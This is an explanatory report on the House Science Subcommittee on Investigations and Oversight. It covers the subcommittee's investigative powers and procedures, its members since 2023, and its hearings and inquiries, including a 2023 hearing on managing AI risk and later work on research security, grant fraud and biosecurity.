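# The House Science Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight since 2023

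## What the subcommittee is and what it can do

The Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight is a panel of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the Science Committee), which oversees much of the US government's civilian research. Its members oversee how science agencies use their money and powers by questioning officials, asking for records and holding hearings. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, has chaired the subcommittee since early 2025, and Emilia Sykes, an Ohio Democrat, is its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. They serve in the 119th Congress, the two-year term that began in January 2025. Jay Obernolte and Valerie Foushee held those positions in the 118th Congress, from 2023 to 2025.

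The House Science Committee has five subcommittees. Four cover specific subjects: Energy, Environment, Space and Aeronautics, and Research and Technology. The fifth, Investigations and Oversight, has no subject of its own. The committee's *Rules of the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2025) states its whole mandate in one sentence: "general and special investigative authority on all matters within the jurisdiction of the Committee."

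### The mandate and the agencies it covers

The committee's rules don't define "general" and "special", but both words appear in Rule X of the *Rules of the House of Representatives*, which assigns each standing committee its subjects. Clause 2, on general oversight, requires each committee to keep under review the laws, programs and agencies within its subjects and to look for conditions that call for new legislation. Clause 3 covers special oversight, which follows a theme across the government, and the Science Committee's theme is nonmilitary research and development. If the committee's rules use the words the same way, "general" authority covers the agencies and laws for which the Science Committee writes bills, and "special" authority covers civilian research anywhere in the government, including at departments that answer mainly to other committees.

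The main agencies within reach are these:

| Agency | What it does | Subcommittee that handles its bills |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Part of the Commerce Department; writes technical standards and guidance, including on AI | Research and Technology |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Funds university research | Research and Technology |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Advises the president and coordinates federal science policy | Research and Technology |
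| NASA | Runs the civilian space program and aeronautics research | Space and Aeronautics |
| Energy Department, research programs and civilian laboratories | Funds and carries out energy research and basic science | Energy |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Forecasts weather; studies climate and oceans | Environment |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), research programs | Supplies the science behind environmental rules | Environment |

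House Rule X lists NIST, NSF and NASA by name. OSTP is not on that list but is covered by the Science Committee's own rules. The House Oversight Committee also oversees OSTP because the office is part of the Executive Office of the President. *House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, places nuclear weapons research under the Armed Services Committee, not the Science Committee. Artificial intelligence is not named in the Science Committee's part of Rule X or in the committee's own list of subjects. It falls under the committee's jurisdiction through NIST, technical standards, computing and scientific research generally.

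Bills on most of those AI-related subjects, including AI standards, ordinarily go to the Research and Technology Subcommittee, whose list of subjects includes NIST, NSF, OSTP, computing, semiconductors and cybersecurity standards. Investigations and Oversight has no such list, so the rules assign it no bills. It can still receive one, because Rule VI of the House Science Committee lets any subcommittee mark up (debate and amend) legislation that the full committee chair refers to it. A subcommittee chair may ask for a referral.

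House Rule X requires a committee with more than 20 members either to create an oversight subcommittee or to have its subcommittees oversee their own fields. The Science Committee does both, so its subcommittees' oversight duties overlap. Two of them can question NIST about the same AI program, but only one can follow up with legislation to amend NIST's governing law.

### How an inquiry proceeds

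Most inquiries begin with a letter, which the subcommittee chair can sign without a vote. Rule VIII(c) of the House Science Committee lets subcommittees conduct general oversight within their jurisdiction, but any investigation in the committee's name needs the approval of the full committee chair. The rule does not define where general oversight ends and an investigation begins, and in a doubtful case the full committee chair has more say. The ranking member may also write to an agency but cannot open an investigation in the committee's name.

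The letter often includes a list of requested records and a deadline, neither of which has legal force. Agency lawyers and committee staff then negotiate over which records matter, what the agency may black out, and whether staff may read papers without keeping copies. Staff interviews are also voluntary, and staff from either party can request one. If a witness refuses to talk, the full committee chair can, after consulting the ranking member, authorize a deposition, in which a member or committee lawyer questions the witness under oath. That power rests on the committee's own Rule X (not House Rule X) and on an order that the House renewed in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025).

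The subcommittee chair chooses a hearing's topic but needs the full committee chair's agreement on the date (Rule VI(e)). Rule III requires a week's public notice, unless the chair and ranking member agree that there is good cause for less or the members vote for less. Two members are enough to take testimony. Witnesses file written statements, normally 48 hours ahead, and speak for five minutes. Federal officials must appear in person. Members of the two parties take turns questioning witnesses for five minutes each. That format makes it hard to pursue an evasive answer. Rule III(c) partly remedies this by letting the chair, on a motion, set aside up to an hour, split equally between the parties, for longer questioning by chosen members or by staff.

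Minority members may call witnesses for at least one day of testimony on the subject of a hearing if a majority of them ask before the hearing ends (Rule III(b)(4)). The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) notes that some committees treat this right as satisfied once the chair has let the minority call one witness. The Science Committee's rules contain no such provision.

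Another way to examine a program is through the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress. The committee's rules do not cover requests to GAO. By statute, GAO must evaluate a federal program when a committee with jurisdiction asks, and under its own protocols it gives requests from chairs and ranking members equal priority. A ranking member who cannot get records from an agency may therefore still get GAO to audit that agency.

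A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, and the subcommittee chair cannot issue one alone. Under the committee's Rule IX, the full committee chair may do so after notifying the ranking member and, where practicable, consulting that member 24 hours ahead, but the ranking member has no veto. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*, the full committee may also authorize a subpoena by vote with a majority of its members present. House rules give subcommittees the same voting power, but the Science Committee has adopted no procedure for using it. House Rule XI allows a committee to delegate its subpoena power only to its own chair, so subcommittee chairs probably do not share that power, even though the committee's Rule I(a)(2) applies its rules to subcommittees and "the respective Chairs".

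The subcommittee can draft an investigative or oversight report at the end of an inquiry, but Rule IV requires a majority vote of the full committee before it can be issued as a committee report. Members who disagree may attach dissenting views. Each party's staff also publishes reports under its own name without a vote, and Rule XII lets each side keep a website for such material.

### Members, chairs and party ratios

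The House elects the members of the Science Committee. Each party's steering committee proposes names, the party's members approve them, and the House adopts a resolution that by custom nobody opposes. Under the committee's Rule VI(c), the full committee chair fills subcommittee seats without a House vote, but needs the ranking member's agreement for the minority's seats.

Republicans and Democrats fill subcommittee posts differently, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing House Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures*. Republicans let the full committee chair write the procedure for choosing subcommittee members and chairs, and the committee's other Republicans may amend it. Democrats bid for posts in order of seniority and then vote on the bids. Republicans also limit a member to three consecutive terms, or six years, as a subcommittee chair or ranking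 member.

The full committee chair sets the subcommittee's party ratio, which must favor the majority at least as much as the full committee's ratio does. The minority therefore cannot win a party-line vote unless members of the majority are absent. The chair and ranking member of the full committee are automatically (ex officio) members of every subcommittee. They may vote, they count toward a quorum, and each may ask for five minutes for an opening statement. Science Committee members who are not on the subcommittee may sit in and take part, but may not vote.

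### If NIST refused: an example

Suppose NIST tests AI models and declines to give the subcommittee its test records. The subcommittee chair can narrow the request, ask for a private briefing, request a GAO review, or call NIST's director to a public hearing. The director might attend and still withhold the records. To compel their release, the subcommittee chair has to persuade the full committee chair to approve an investigation and issue a subpoena. A threat to NIST's budget would have to come from the Appropriations Committee, and the Research and Technology Subcommittee handles the bills that set NIST's duties.

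If NIST defied the subpoena, neither chair could enforce it, because House Rule XI reserves that decision to the full House. Usually the committee recommends a finding of contempt and the full House votes on it. For example, the House Oversight Committee's *House Report 119-469* (2026) recommended holding former Secretary of State Hillary Clinton in contempt for refusing to comply with a subpoena. After a contempt vote, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it has long declined to prosecute officials who withhold material on a president's claim of executive privilege. The House can sue instead, but a lawsuit can easily outlast a two-year Congress. In practice, the subpoena is useful mostly because it prompts the two sides to bargain.

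The ranking member has fewer options. The Justice Department took the view in a 2017 legal opinion, *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight*, that only the two houses, their committees and subcommittees, or the chairs of those bodies may conduct oversight. On that view, NIST need not answer a ranking member's letter. This is the executive branch's account of its own obligations, and legal scholars have criticized it, but agencies can act on it. A federal law lets seven members of the House Oversight Committee demand information from an agency, but it doesn't give the Science Committee's minority that power. Since 2023 the House has also required the Oversight chair to be one of the seven, according to the Congressional Research Service.

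The minority can still apply pressure. The ranking member can question NIST's director at a hearing, join with other minority members to call outside witnesses, ask GAO for a review, and move that the committee issue a subpoena. The subpoena motion fails if the majority votes together against it. Any member may also introduce a resolution of inquiry, which asks the president or directs a department head to supply facts. If the committee does not act on the resolution in time, its sponsor can try to force a vote on the House floor, unless the House has suspended the deadline. The minority can staff this work because Rule XIII gives it a third of what is left of the committee's budget after shared administrative salaries.

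### How far the panel can reach a private AI company

The subcommittee chair may write to any company, and the company may ignore the letter. To compel an answer, the subcommittee needs the full committee, and its questions must relate to the Science Committee's subjects, because courts require a congressional subpoena to serve a valid legislative purpose. That link is easy to show for a company that takes federal research money, tests its models with NIST or uses an Energy Department supercomputer, but weaker for a company with no such ties. The Science Committee's own rules list government policy on the development and commercialization of technology among its subjects, which could cover almost any AI developer, but a committee cannot use its own rules to expand the jurisdiction the House has given it.

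Other House committees have stronger claims to jurisdiction over much of AI policy. *Rules of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025) lists the jurisdiction the House gives that committee, which includes consumer protection, interstate commerce and the regulation of communications. A complaint that a chatbot harmed its users would fit better there than in the Science Committee, which would be well suited to examining whether a developer's safety tests follow NIST guidance.

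Under a valid subpoena, a company is in some ways easier to compel than an agency. It has no executive privilege of its own, and the Justice Department has less reason to shield it from prosecution. A claim of attorney-client privilege counts only if the chair accepts it, and the chair's ruling can be appealed to the committee (Rule III(d)). But the subcommittee cannot fine a company, order changes to a model or block its release.

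## 2023 to 2025: Obernolte, Foushee and the first AI hearing

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had been the subcommittee's ranking member for the previous two years, became its chair in early 2023, after Republicans won control of the House. Thomas (2023), in *Leadership Turnover Gives Science Committee a New Look*, noted that Obernolte held an engineering degree from Caltech and a master's degree in artificial intelligence from UCLA, and owned a video game studio. Valerie Foushee, the new ranking member, was a first-term Democrat and former state politician from North Carolina's Research Triangle.

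### Members

Three other Republicans joined Obernolte in February 2023: Brian Babin of Texas, Max Miller of Ohio and Rich McCormick of Georgia. Vince Fong of California took a fifth Republican seat in June 2024. Foushee's Democratic colleagues were Kevin Mullin of California and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma and Zoe Lofgren of California, the chair and ranking member of the full House Science Committee, sat ex officio. Counting them, the subcommittee had six Republicans and four Democrats on the committee's July 2024 roster.

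The House Science Committee's record for February 29, 2024 and its *Opening Statements* page for June 13 both list Obernolte as chair. Some reference pages from 2024 instead list Mike Collins of Georgia, who then chaired the Research and Technology Subcommittee.

### Hearings and inquiries

The subcommittee held at least six hearings in the 118th Congress, only one of them about AI, according to the House Science Committee's *Committee Schedule* and *Hearings* pages.

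| Date | Subject | Held with |
|---|---|---|
| May 10, 2023 | The Energy Department's handling of three recent laws | Energy Subcommittee |
| September 20, 2023 | A proposed rule on federal contractors' greenhouse gas emissions | None |
| October 18, 2023 | Managing the risks of AI | Research and Technology Subcommittee |
| November 30, 2023 | The private climate-target body chosen for the contractor rule | Environment Subcommittee |
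| February 29, 2024 | The danger of electric-vehicle fires to first responders | None |
| June 13, 2024 | California's emissions rule for trains | None |

The May 2023 hearing covered the 2021 infrastructure law, the Inflation Reduction Act and the CHIPS and Science Act, which gave the Energy Department new money or new research duties. Members also examined the department's recent reorganization, according to Hill Heat's *Return on Unprecedented Investment* (2023). Geraldine Richmond, the department's under secretary for science and innovation, testified.

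Two hearings dealt with a Biden administration proposal on greenhouse gas disclosure. According to Hill Heat's *CEQ Testimony on Proposed Disclosure of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2023), a company that received between $7.5 million and $50 million in federal funds in the previous year would have to disclose its direct emissions and those from the energy it bought. A company that received more than $50 million would also have to disclose emissions elsewhere in its supply chain and from the use of its products, and set science-based targets for cutting emissions. In September the subcommittee heard from groups that the rule would affect. The November hearing covered the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) and its selection of the Science Based Targets initiative, a private organization that checks companies' climate goals.

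This was the subcommittee's most sustained campaign of the period. In May 2024 Lucas pressed CEQ for documents that he said it was withholding from the committee's investigation. The government withdrew the rule in January 2025, and Obernolte and Babin publicly celebrated. Donald Trump had won the presidential election by then, so it is hard to tell how much the committee's pressure mattered.

The other 2024 inquiries on the subcommittee's House Science Committee page also went out mainly in the names of the full committee's leaders, and none was about AI. In a bipartisan research security case, Lucas and Lofgren investigated Optica, an optics society, over its use of undisclosed money from the Chinese company Huawei to support research in the United States. Committee leaders also questioned how NOAA compiled its reports on weather disasters, and pressed the Energy Department over its pause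 on new approvals of liquefied natural gas exports. In March 2024 Lucas called on President Biden to name a new acting inspector general for the Commerce Department, which includes NIST.

### The October 2023 hearing

On October 18, 2023, the subcommittee held a joint hearing with the Research and Technology Subcommittee on managing the risks of AI. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and the European Union was drafting a law that would regulate AI systems according to their risk. According to the hearing's charter, the House Science Committee's *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023), the purpose was to review the methods available for managing AI risks, identify gaps in the research and consider where more investment was needed.

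Much of the discussion started from the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST had published that January. Congress had ordered it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, a law the Science Committee helped to write, so members were partly reviewing their own work. The framework is voluntary guidance for organizations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI systems, and NIST cannot penalize a company that ignores it. It groups risk management under four headings: govern (assign responsibility), map (identify the risks in a given setting), measure (test for them) and manage (decide what to do about them).

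Committee staff noted in the hearing charter that there was no common standard for testing generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They also wrote that audits of AI systems could not become routine until people agreed on what counts as bias or harm and how to check for it.

Members of both parties praised the framework but differed on what should follow it. Lucas (2023), in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*, warned against rushing to regulate and called the European approach particularly prescriptive. He did not rule out regulation, but he objected that senators were holding confidential meetings with technology companies and that the White House was issuing reports and executive orders "somewhat haphazardly" instead of building on NIST's work. Haley Stevens of Michigan, the ranking Democrat on the Research and Technology Subcommittee, saw the same White House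 actions as a swift response to real threats.

In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Lofgren (2023) went further than Lucas by saying AI regulation would be necessary. She left open whether one set of rules could cover all AI or whether each sector needed its own, but leaned toward the second because the same system can carry different risks in different uses. She also wanted technical tools to track AI systems' use of copyrighted work. She suggested requiring risk management for the AI systems that federal agencies and contractors adopt as one way to spread good practice. That would make voluntary guidance a condition of doing business with the government, but she cautioned that it would first need mature standards and trained staff.

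Stevens (2023), in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, similarly said that agencies and most private organizations lacked staff who could understand and respond to AI risks. She asked how NIST planned to get more organizations to adopt the framework and when it would produce versions for particular sectors. Members also called for more money for AI research, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *House Committee on Science, Space and Technology Holds Hearing* (2023).

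### What the witnesses asked for

Elham Tabassi, the NIST official at the hearing, defended the framework as a way to reduce AI's harms and find opportunities to increase its benefits. MeriTalk reported that she told members the economy depends on standards and measurements, and that this was especially true for AI.

Michael Kratsios wanted agencies to carry out existing laws before Congress passed new ones. He had been the government's chief technology officer under President Trump and would later testify to the committee as director of OSTP. In 2023 he was managing director of Scale AI, a company that helps developers refine and test their models. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Kratsios (2023) cited a Stanford study which found that agencies had met fewer than 40 percent of 45 legal requirements in the AI in Government Act and two executive orders. The White House budget office,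 for example, had still not published required guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI.

This was the easiest testimony for an oversight panel to act on, because the subcommittee needed no new legislation to ask each agency which requirements it had missed and why.

Kratsios proposed that future rules match the amount of testing to the risk of each use, so that an AI system that diagnoses disease would face stricter tests than one that recommends films. He suggested that the Energy Department's national laboratories, with their supercomputers and scientific staff, could be the natural place to assess the risks of the most advanced models. He also urged Congress to establish and fund the National AI Research Resource, a proposed pool of computing power and data for researchers. Scale had a commercial interest in more testing. Kratsios told members that the company worked on nearly all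 the leading language models and had built the platform for a public event that August at which more than 2,000 people probed eight models for flaws.

Caleb Watney, co-chief executive of the Institute for Progress, a think tank on innovation policy, concentrated on research funding. Companies were making models more capable much faster than they were making them secure, fair or understandable, argued Watney (2023), in *Written Testimony of Caleb Watney*. He called this a market failure: a company has more to gain from finding a new product than from explaining how its model reaches decisions. He wanted federal money for four kinds of research:

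- **Interpretability**, the study of how a model produces its outputs. Watney suggested an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project.
- **Defensive cybersecurity**, both to stop foreign governments from stealing advanced models and to protect power grids and hospitals from attackers who use AI.
- **Benchmarks**, the tests used to compare models. Companies could pick the ones that flattered their products, so Watney proposed public rankings like those NIST already ran for face recognition software.
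- **Privacy-preserving methods**, which let developers build accurate models without direct access to sensitive data.

Watney also proposed a way to pay for it. OpenAI had set up a $1 million grant program for defensive cybersecurity, which he considered far too small to change the direction of research. He said NSF could bring together companies, charities and government to fund a much larger one. NSF and NIST had recently gained "other transaction authority", which lets an agency make flexible agreements outside the usual rules for contracts and grants. Watney warned that agencies are often reluctant to use this authority without prompting from Congress, and he asked the committee to prompt them.

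Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wanted binding rules. Her *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (2023) called "artificial intelligence" a marketing term. She preferred to talk about automation because she thought it prompted more useful questions about what is being automated, who benefits, who is harmed and who is accountable. She wrote that ChatGPT repeatedly produces a likely next word and creates an illusion of understanding, which readers complete by imagining a mind behind the text.

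Bender asked for four legal protections. She wanted people to know when they are reading synthetic text or when an automated system has helped make a decision about them. Developers should disclose a system's training data and how well it performs. A named person or organization should be accountable for any harm the system's output causes, and the people harmed should have recourse. She also asked for national funding for research in the humanities and social sciences on how technology affects society.

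Bender's proposals would have required new law, most of it outside the Science Committee's jurisdiction. Watney's fitted the committee much better.

### Foushee on existential risk

In *Ranking Member Foushee Opening Statement for Hearing on AI Risk Management*, Foushee (2023) argued that the debate had become too fixed on existential risks, such as the end of human civilization, which she called speculative. She accepted that these were "legitimate subjects for research inquiry" but said they should not rank above concrete problems of equity, bias, privacy, cybersecurity and disinformation, which were already affecting people. She asked for better scientific tests, with NIST in a leading role, and for federal funding of research into both the benefits and the risks of AI.

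Bender's written testimony, prepared before the hearing, comes closest to a reply. Foushee accepted research on existential risk, but Bender called talk of malevolent thinking machines "a deflection and a distraction". Bender argued that it deflected by locating the danger in the technology rather than in the choices of the people who build and use it, and distracted from harms such as discrimination in housing and employment, surveillance, and the replacement of health care and other services with automated systems.

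The point about responsibility is strong, but Bender was answering a narrow version of the worry. An AI system could cause a catastrophe without being sentient or malevolent, either by pursuing a badly chosen goal or because a person used it as a weapon. Foushee's ranking has a different problem. Present harms come with evidence and identifiable victims, which is a good reason to act on them, but research to prevent a catastrophe has to begin before there is evidence of one. The subcommittees had not invited a specialist in catastrophic risk, so there was no obvious witness to make this argument.

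The two sets of concerns also overlap more than either statement suggests. Foushee listed cybersecurity as a present problem, and Watney's example of an AI-assisted attack on hospitals or a regional power grid would be both a familiar kind of crime and a disaster. Watney argued that interpretability research would be valuable whether someone was worried about current systems or future ones. Committee staff wrote in the charter that AI could already cause immediate harm and also posed long-term risks.

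### The letter to NIST

Less than two weeks after the hearing, on October 30, President Biden signed an executive order that gave NIST many new duties on AI. NIST announced in November that it was creating an AI Safety Institute, which would write technical guidance and fund outside research on AI safety.

On December 14, 2023, six members of the Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about how the institute would spend that money. Lucas and Lofgren led the letter. The chairs and ranking members of the two subcommittees that held the October hearing also signed: Obernolte and Foushee for Investigations and Oversight, and Collins and Stevens for Research and Technology. A press release from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), lists all six.

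The members supported NIST's work on AI but criticized the field it was about to fund. Findings in AI safety were "often self-referential", they wrote, and had not been revised in response to expert criticism. Researchers disagreed about the field's scope and basic definitions. Good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop, and the members did not want NIST to rush. They expected it to award money openly and to hold AI safety researchers to the same scientific standards as anyone else with a federal grant. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that they particularly wanted to avoid paying for invalid tests or for research that companies kept secret.

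The criticism was reasonable, since the field was young and much of its work appeared online without formal review. But disagreement over definitions was also a reason to fund NIST, whose job includes settling such questions. The letter's only formal request was for a staff briefing on the institute's grant process and its plans for the money.

Obernolte soon showed that he wanted the institute to succeed. In February 2024, he and Stevens led a letter asking the House Appropriations Committee for an additional $10 million to establish it. Lofgren and three other members also signed, but Foushee did not (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

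The subcommittee did not hold another AI hearing in 2024. The House Science Committee calendar lists a February 6 hearing on AI in scientific discovery under the Research and Technology Subcommittee and the Energy Subcommittee. Three weeks later, Obernolte's subcommittee met to discuss electric-vehicle fires.

### The House AI task force

Obernolte's main work on AI in 2024 took place outside the Science Committee. That February, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up a task force on AI with 12 members from each party. Obernolte was its chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was its co-chair. Foushee was a member, as was McCormick, who later succeeded Obernolte as the subcommittee's chair.

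The task force could recommend laws but had no power to write bills or issue subpoenas. Its final report, published in December 2024, contained 89 recommendations on subjects including government use of AI, copyright and health care. The task force's members generally favored letting existing agencies regulate AI in their own sectors, much as Kratsios had proposed at the October 2023 hearing and Lofgren had tentatively suggested.

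The report did not settle how far Congress should override state AI laws. Obernolte took a firmer position in May 2025, when he defended a proposed ten-year moratorium on state regulation at an Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing. According to Tech Policy Press' *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on AI Regulation*, he hoped the moratorium would last "months, not years", but thought it would push everyone to negotiate.

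## Since 2025: McCormick, Sykes and the subcommittee's main work

Republicans kept the House in the 2024 elections, but the Science Committee got a new chair, Brian Babin of Texas, who succeeded Frank Lucas. On January 30, 2025, Babin announced McCormick as chair of the Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee. Democrats announced Sykes as ranking member six days later. Obernolte and Foushee stayed on the full committee. Obernolte became chair of the Research and Technology Subcommittee, and Foushee became ranking member of the Space and Aeronautics Subcommittee.

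Obernolte therefore took his AI expertise to the panel that handles most AI bills. In *Rep. Jay Obernolte Named Chairman of Key Science Subcommittee* (2025), his office told constituents that he would lead on AI and innovation. In his own office's announcement, *Congressman McCormick Appointed Chairman of Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee* (2025), Rich McCormick promised oversight and accountability and looked forward to working with NASA, NSF, NIST and OSTP. He did not mention AI or any particular inquiry. Babin praised McCormick's experience as a veteran and a physician.

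### Members

As of November 2026 the subcommittee had eight regular members, five Republicans and three Democrats:

| Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|
| Rich McCormick, Georgia (chair) | Emilia Sykes, Ohio (ranking member) |
| Daniel Webster, Florida | Suzanne Bonamici, Oregon |
| Darrell Issa, California | Luz Rivas, California |
| Pat Harrigan, North Carolina | |
| Nick Begich, Alaska | |

Babin and Zoe Lofgren, still the full committee's ranking member, sit ex officio. McCormick is the only regular member who also held a regular seat on the subcommittee in the 118th Congress, although Bonamici served on it from 2019 to 2021.

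### Hearings

The subcommittee held seven hearings between January 2025 and the start of December 2026, according to lists published separately by the House Science Committee's Republicans and Democrats.

| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| March 5, 2025 | Threats to US-funded research |
| June 26, 2025 | The Justice40 initiative |
| December 18, 2025 | Research security rules |
| February 24, 2026 | Policy options for building more data centers for AI |
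| April 15, 2026 | The state of scientific publishing |
| June 24, 2026 | Fraud in federal research grants |
| September 16, 2026 | Biotechnology and biosecurity |

The subcommittee may have held an eighth hearing, on AI and agricultural chemicals, which took place on May 20, 2025. The House Science Committee Democrats' list includes that hearing but does not show which panel called it. The list also includes a hearing on NOAA's transparency and scientific integrity, again without showing the panel. It was due on May 14, but the committee postponed it and has not since held a hearing under that title.

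### Research security

McCormick's first hearing as chair covered threats to federally funded research. The subcommittee returned to the subject in December 2025 to examine how agencies were carrying out two sets of rules, including National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which President Trump signed in January 2021. The memorandum directed agencies to standardize what researchers must disclose about foreign jobs and funding. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must also run research security programs.

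The other was the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which bars people in "malign" foreign talent recruitment programs from working on federal research awards. These programs pay scientists, sometimes on condition that they pass on their research or hide the arrangement. The law also requires universities with NSF funding to report gifts and contracts worth $50,000 or more from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

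Supporters of strict enforcement argue that a foreign government can otherwise get the results of American research without paying for it, including work with military or commercial value. In September 2025 the committee's leaders raised concerns about the foreign theft of cancer research, according to House Science Committee Republicans. Universities and civil liberties groups worry more about the burdens of enforcement. They argue that disclosure takes time, that most basic research is meant for publication anyway, and that suspicion of foreign ties can drive away talented scientists. In 2022, after several prosecutions had collapsed, the Justice Department closed its China Initiative, a program aimed partly at academics with undisclosed Chinese ties.

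The parties mostly agree on the rules. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act with votes from both, and Lucas and Lofgren investigated Optica together in 2024. The parties disagree more about what most threatens American research. Lofgren blames the Trump administration for a brain drain and for damage to scientific institutions, and wants oversight to start with those problems.

### Justice40

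The June 2025 hearing was about Justice40, a Biden administration policy that aimed to direct 40 percent of the overall benefits of certain federal spending, including on clean energy and pollution cleanup, to disadvantaged communities. White House officials mapped the places that qualified, based on measures such as income, pollution and health. At the Energy Department, many applicants for funding had to explain how their projects would help local communities, and reviewers considered the answers when scoring applications.

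The committee titled the hearing *Justice for Whom?*, which hinted at the majority's doubts. Critics of Justice40 said "benefits" was too loose a measure to audit, because an agency could count jobs, cleaner air or lower bills. They also objected to judging energy projects partly on social goals. Supporters replied that poor communities bear more than their share of pollution and energy costs, and that earlier federal spending had often failed to reach them.

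Both sides had a point, since a community can need help even if the government can't reliably tell whether the help arrived. But Trump had revoked the order behind Justice40 five months earlier, on his first day back in office, so the subcommittee could ask where the money had gone but had no current program to correct.

### Grant fraud

In June 2026 the subcommittee took up the False Claims Act, the government's main civil law against fraud by people and organizations that receive federal money. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers.

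The hearing was to cover lies in applications for research money, failures to disclose foreign gifts and contracts, and failures to meet cybersecurity requirements, according to Hill Heat's *The False Claims Act's Role in Combating Grant Fraud* (2026). *House Science Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Federal Research Funds*, from the social science lobbying association COSSA, lists witnesses from the Justice Department and from the inspector general's offices at NASA and NSF, which investigate fraud in those agencies' programs.

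Sykes used her time to press the Justice Department about a fourth use of the False Claims Act, against diversity initiatives at universities and research institutions. In January 2025 Trump had ordered agencies to make grant recipients certify that they run no diversity programs that violate federal discrimination law, and to treat those certifications as grounds for cases under the act. In *Ranking Member Sykes Calls Out Trump Administration’s Attacks on Science* (2026), from her office, Sykes said that Republicans on the committee seemed "too afraid" to take an honest look at what the president had done.

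The two parties were talking about different kinds of falsehood. Whether a professor invented data or hid a Chinese contract is a question of fact, but whether a scholarship or hiring program breaks discrimination law is often legally disputed. The act covers only claims that are knowingly false, so a university that misreads the law in good faith has a defense. But a university facing triple damages may drop a lawful program instead of testing that defense in court. Sykes's objection therefore has some force, though it isn't an argument against using the act for ordinary fraud.

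### Biosecurity

The September 2026 hearing was about whether federal rules on dangerous biological research had kept up with the science. Much of the argument concerns gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The most controversial experiments make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists who defend some of this work say it helps them prepare for pandemics, while critics fear it could start one.

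In an opening statement published by House Science Committee Republicans (2026), McCormick said that the government paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014 and introduced case-by-case reviews in 2017. He said that later experience, particularly with federally funded research involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology, had raised serious questions about how well those reviews worked. He welcomed Trump's May 2025 executive order, which directs agencies to restrict support for dangerous research that lacks adequate safeguards and calls for better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. But he added that an order "is only as strong as its implementation" and that the committee had to check for loopholes, including for research abroad or without federal funding.

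This was one of the few times McCormick publicly gave the subcommittee a task that involved overseeing a Trump policy. He also welcomed the use of AI in drug discovery and protein design, but warned that the same tools could make it easier to find and analyze dangerous biological information. He wanted to keep federal support, open datasets and widely available AI services from making attacks easier. He then described two of his own bills, which had other aims. One would train more biotechnology workers, and the other would coordinate American biotechnology diplomacy.

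Babin's statement focused on competition with China. He cited the BIOSECURE Act, which Congress passed in December 2025 to restrict federal purchases and contracts involving biotechnology companies that the government considers a security concern.

### The majority's inquiries

Outside hearings, the majority's inquiries included a December 2025 investigation of alleged misconduct in agencies' civil rights offices. The clearest example of routine agency oversight was a letter Babin and McCormick sent to NIST's director, Arvind Raman, on November 17, 2026, about the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that advise small and medium-sized manufacturers.

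The Commerce Department's inspector general had published four critical reports on the partnership. One, from September 2024, found that nearly half of the fiscal year 2022 sales gains it reviewed were unreliable, and that NIST had used inaccurate data to overstate the program's economic impact to Congress. An August 2026 audit questioned more than $20 million in costs at the Ohio program. NIST had agreed to make changes, but House Science Committee Republicans (2026) reported that 22 of the inspector general's 23 recommendations were still open. The two chairs asked for a briefing by December 11 on what NIST had fixed and how much money it had recovered.

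The letter shows what the subcommittee can do with modest powers. Because auditors had already documented the problems, McCormick could establish them without a subpoena and only needed NIST to explain why it had not finished fixing them.

GAO reviews can take longer than a chair's time in office. In October 2026 GAO reported problems with the cost estimates and contingency plans for NOAA's next weather satellites. The Science Committee had asked for that review in the previous Congress.

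### The minority's unanswered letters

Democrats ran their own inquiries, many of them in Lofgren's name. By October 2026 she was complaining that three federal agencies had failed to cooperate. She wrote to EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin on October 13, and to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Energy Secretary Chris Wright on October 16. She demanded that all three answer her earlier requests by November 6, three days after the midterm elections.

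Lofgren's broadest complaint was about Commerce, the parent department of NIST and NOAA. She wrote that in nearly two years the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests or produced any relevant records, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). She also called the Energy Department's response to oversight unacceptable.

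The EPA had also produced no records, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Demands Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Since January 2025 Lofgren had asked it several times for internal documents and communications about its policies and activities. She told Zeldin that complying with congressional oversight was "an obligation, not a choice." The executive branch does not accept that this obligation covers a ranking member's requests. Lofgren also warned that a lack of cooperation would not block the committee's oversight "permanently."

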